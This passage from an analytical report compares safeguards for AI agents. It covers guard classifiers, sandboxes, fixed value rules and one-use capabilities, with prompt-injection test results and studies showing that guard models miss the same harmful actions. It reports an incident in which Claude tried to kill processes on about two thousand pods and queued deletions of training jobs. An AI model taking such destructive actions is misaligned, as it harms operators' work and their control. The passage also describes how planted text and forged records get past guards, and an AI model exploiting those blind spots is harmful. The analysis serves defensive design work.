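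Human review also got worse as sessions went on. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. A person who saw only a few difficult cases might stay more alert, but the study didn't test this.

The 13.6% probably understates the figure for an engineer working on a system they care about, since the testers had no project of their own at stake. Each session contained only one planted command, so the study didn't test what happens when an agent keeps trying. The commands were obviously dangerous, which suits a classifier with a list of harms and leaves out cases like a harmless-looking `make clean`. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the comparison omits how many harmless commands each reviewer would have blocked.

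Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. That miss rate is far too high when the guard is a production database's only protection.

### The prompt-injection test by Trajectory Labs

Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection against Claude Code and Codex. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, did not share them with Anthropic, and ran each one 10 times against the versions current on July 17, 2026. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

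None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 5.83% of the time under Auto-review and 19.03% of the time in Full Access mode, which has no sandbox or reviewer.

Auto mode could hardly have improved the Claude models' results, because attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without it. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. With auto-review, successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol fell from about 137 to 42. The test is therefore better evidence for OpenAI's guard than for Anthropic's, although Codex's sandbox may explain some of the drop. The results also suggest that the choice of agent can matter more than the choice of guard, since the Claude models did better without a guard than GPT-5.6 Sol did with one.

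Zero successes across the 72 scenarios put the true success rate below about 4%, with 95% confidence. The limit would be about 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent, but ten tries at the same scenario are not ten independent attacks. The 4% limit applies only to attacks like these, which the attackers had optimized against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and did not adapt to the models in the test. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection for both products, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. Anthropic says the results mainly measure the underlying models.

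An attack from outside the test set soon succeeded much more often. Willison (2026) describes this attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who reports that it works against Opus 5 in auto mode about 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious program and issued a command to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. A second layer can therefore do harm as well as fail to help, because it can block an action that would stop an attack.

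### How often models miss the same actions

A designer who doesn't trust one guard model might add another from a different company. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether this works. The test used 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which a guard should block. The layers were a set of 174 fixed text patterns and several language models acting as judges.

Two Claude models, a Haiku and an Opus, each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If their misses had been independent, the share missed by both would have been 1.1%, but it was 5.2%. The fixed rules alone missed 13.4%. Adding one of the two models to the rules reduced this to 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

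Yang expresses this as the number of independent layers that a combination is worth:

n = ln P / ln g,

where P is the share that all the layers miss and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. For the two Claude judges, n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. The rules and one judge were worth about 2.1, slightly more than two independent layers, which is within the range of chance.

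Using judges from different companies made little difference. Together, a model from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek were worth 1.26 or 1.38 layers, depending on whether a verdict that asks for human review counts as a catch. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests this is partly because developers train on overlapping public text, build on common base models, and evaluate with the same tests. Some actions may also be hard for any judge to recognize as harmful. Yang estimated that such difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the excess shared misses, depending on how he measured it, so the cause remains uncertain.

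A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added to other layers. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's misses by 20%, but when three judges also checked the actions, the extra rules caught nothing the judges had missed.

These results don't show that a list of text patterns is a good partner for every guard. The rules' developers had tuned or patched them on much of the test data. The rules missed 52.9% of 87 harmful actions in areas they didn't target, such as cloud identity and infrastructure. On another team's data, the combination of rules and a judge performed only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The tests also included no attacker who adapted to the layers, and the judges saw only the action, so the tests didn't measure whether a judge misreads a user's permission.

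Studies of other tasks have found similar overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

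k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the judges are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models' errors on estimation questions, which makes 30 answers worth about 1.65 independent ones.

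Better models may not solve this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. These figures don't convert directly into miss rates for guards, which only allow or block. But the findings suggest that as guard models improve, they will miss fewer actions they should block, but a larger share of those misses may be common to all of them.

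Giving the layers different information seems to help more than using models from different developers. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) had language models check payments against one of three records: an invoice, the company's own record of the supplier, or the supplier's website. Every attack that reliably got a model to approve a fraudulent payment relied on one of these records and misled only the models that read it. Several models reading the same forged invoice therefore provide little more protection than one.

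A rule that required approvals based on at least two records blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety. But one attack made so many models refuse a correct payment that the remaining approvals all rested on a single record, so the two-record rule blocked the payment. Adding an ordinary program that compared the payment's fields with the company's record solved this for the attacks that Zanolini measured, because persuasive text has no effect on such a program.

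Anthropic similarly argues that the protections from auto mode's probe and classifier compound, because text that gets past the probe never reaches the classifier. This is plausible for planted instructions, though Anthropic has published no figures on how often both layers fail together. It is less convincing for planted facts, because a false account number contains no instruction for the probe to detect, and the classifier's input may show only a payment of the kind the user requested.

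### One refund under four designs

Suppose a shop employee asks an agent to handle the refund for order 318, a $60 jacket that arrived torn. The customer paid from account A. The latest message from the customer's email address says account A has closed and asks for the refund to go to account B. Such messages are sometimes genuine, but an attacker who broke into the customer's email wrote this one.

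**Full credentials with a guard.** The agent holds the shop's payment credentials, and a guard model checks each call, as in auto mode without a sandbox. The guard decides whether the money may go to account B. If it reads only the employee's request and the proposed call, it sees a requested refund and an account number it can't trace. If it blocked every account the employee hadn't named, it would also block the correct refund to account A. If it also reads the message, the attacker's explanation could persuade it to approve account B.

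A second guard model reading the same message would probably make the same mistake. The loss might also exceed $60, because the credentials work for any order and any amount. In return for these risks, the shop gets an agent that needs almost no setup and rarely interrupts anyone.

**A sandbox with review at its edge.** The agent can read orders and draft replies, but it can't reach the payment service until a reviewer approves the call, as in Auto-review. The reviewer makes the same decision about account B as the guard in the first design, and can make the same mistake. The sandbox helps with everything else the agent does. If planted text leads the agent to run a script that sends customer records to an outside server, the sandbox stops the script even if no one recognizes it as harmful.

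Sandboxes take more work to maintain. Anthropic notes that someone has to configure each new capability, and that anything needing network access weakens the isolation. Sandboxes can also make agents less effective. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks with and without strict limits on the network, files and privileges. Under the strictest limits, every agent's completion rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Seven of the tasks became impossible. A refund agent needs much less from its machine than a coding agent does, so its losses would probably be smaller.

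**Fixed rules on values.** A program such as ScopeGate checks that the refund goes to the account that paid for the order, and that total refunds for the order don't exceed its price. The person who wrote the rule made the decision in advance, so the program refuses account B whatever the message says. CaMeL's labels could also show that account B came from a message, but the shop would still need a rule for how to handle that.

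The rule has to cover every route to the payment. If the agent can also edit an order's payment details, planted text might lead it to replace account A with account B first, and the refund would then pass. The rule mainly inconveniences customers whose accounts really have closed. If 20 of 1,000 refunds name a new account and 2 of those are forged, staff have to handle all 20. They could call the phone number on the original order, which is a second source, since rereading the message wouldn't help them much.

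When the employee opens the request, the shop's software gives the agent a capability, which is a reference that can refund up to $60 for order 318, once, to the account that paid. The agent chooses whether to use it and how much to refund, but has nowhere to enter an account. The employee and the software have set everything else. If the agent hands the job to another agent, a system like DelegateGuard would stop it from passing on broader permission.

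The agent can still refund a jacket that was never torn. If the shop later has a model read messages and create references for new accounts, the attacker can influence the payment again. This design takes the most work to build, because the payment service has to support such references and something has to issue one for every refund. A person still has to handle genuine changes of account.

The designs differ most in what they do with requests other than the original one:

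| What happens | Full credentials with a guard | Sandbox with review | Fixed rules | Capability for one refund |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A forged message names account B | Guard decides | Reviewer decides | Refused | Impossible |
| A genuine message names account B | Guard decides | Reviewer decides | Refused until staff help | Impossible until staff help |
| Planted text asks for a refund of order 319 to the account that paid for it | Guard decides | Reviewer decides | Allowed | Impossible |
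| The customer lies about the damage | Guard might notice | Reviewer might notice | Allowed | Allowed |

A guard model is most useful for the last row. A rule about account numbers can't settle whether a photograph shows a torn jacket or whether a customer's story makes sense, because those questions require judgement. A shop could therefore use a capability to fix the account and the maximum amount, and a guard to flag doubtful claims. If the guard made a mistake, the shop would lose at most $60, and the money would go to the account that had paid for the jacket.

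### Judgement and enforcement

OpenAI's case for a guard model is that nobody can write rules for everything an agent may need to do. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" compared with traditional security systems, meaning that its verdicts are less predictable than those of a fixed rule, but it can assess a request that no rule's author expected. In an incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of containers running on a cluster) during a long session and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode stopped the commands. Killing a process is an everyday action, so a rule against it would have blocked a lot of ordinary work.

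Users' own permission rules are also often too loose to protect them. By June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules covered whole interpreters such as Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Users get more protection from an imperfect guard they leave on than from a strict sandbox they switch off.

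The opposing case is that preventing an attacker from causing serious harm shouldn't depend on a model's judgement. Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, and would prefer agents to run without access to data or tools that could do harm if someone misled the agents. After Rehberger's attack, he agreed with Rehberger's advice to run unattended agents in a container, virtual machine or operating-system sandbox, with limited network access and no reachable passwords or keys. These limits hold whether or not a model recognizes the attack, while a guard's measured miss rate applies only to the kinds of attack that somebody has tried.

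This argument is stronger when an attacker can try repeatedly and a single success does serious damage, while OpenAI's is stronger when the work is varied and mistakes are easy to reverse. A guard model suits a coding agent that edits a project under version control, in a sandbox without production credentials, because nobody could list everything its users ask for and they can undo most errors. Enforced limits are better for payments, access rights and the release of private data, because the permitted values are usually easy to list and a mistake may be permanent.

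Some users already divide their work in roughly this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that use auto mode. At the robotics company Nuro, engineers set fixed rules against the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes, and one engineer goes back to approving actions himself when Claude reviews a colleague's code. At Garner Health, a manager configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks every call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they are examples of careful use and don't show what most users do.

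Production infrastructure is the hardest case because the work is too varied for a short list of rules and mistakes can be severe. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves. Its own study casts some doubt on this advice, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. An engineer who checks three important changes a day, with time to look at what each will do, may well do better than a tester clicking through dozens of routine prompts, but the study did not measure that kind of review.
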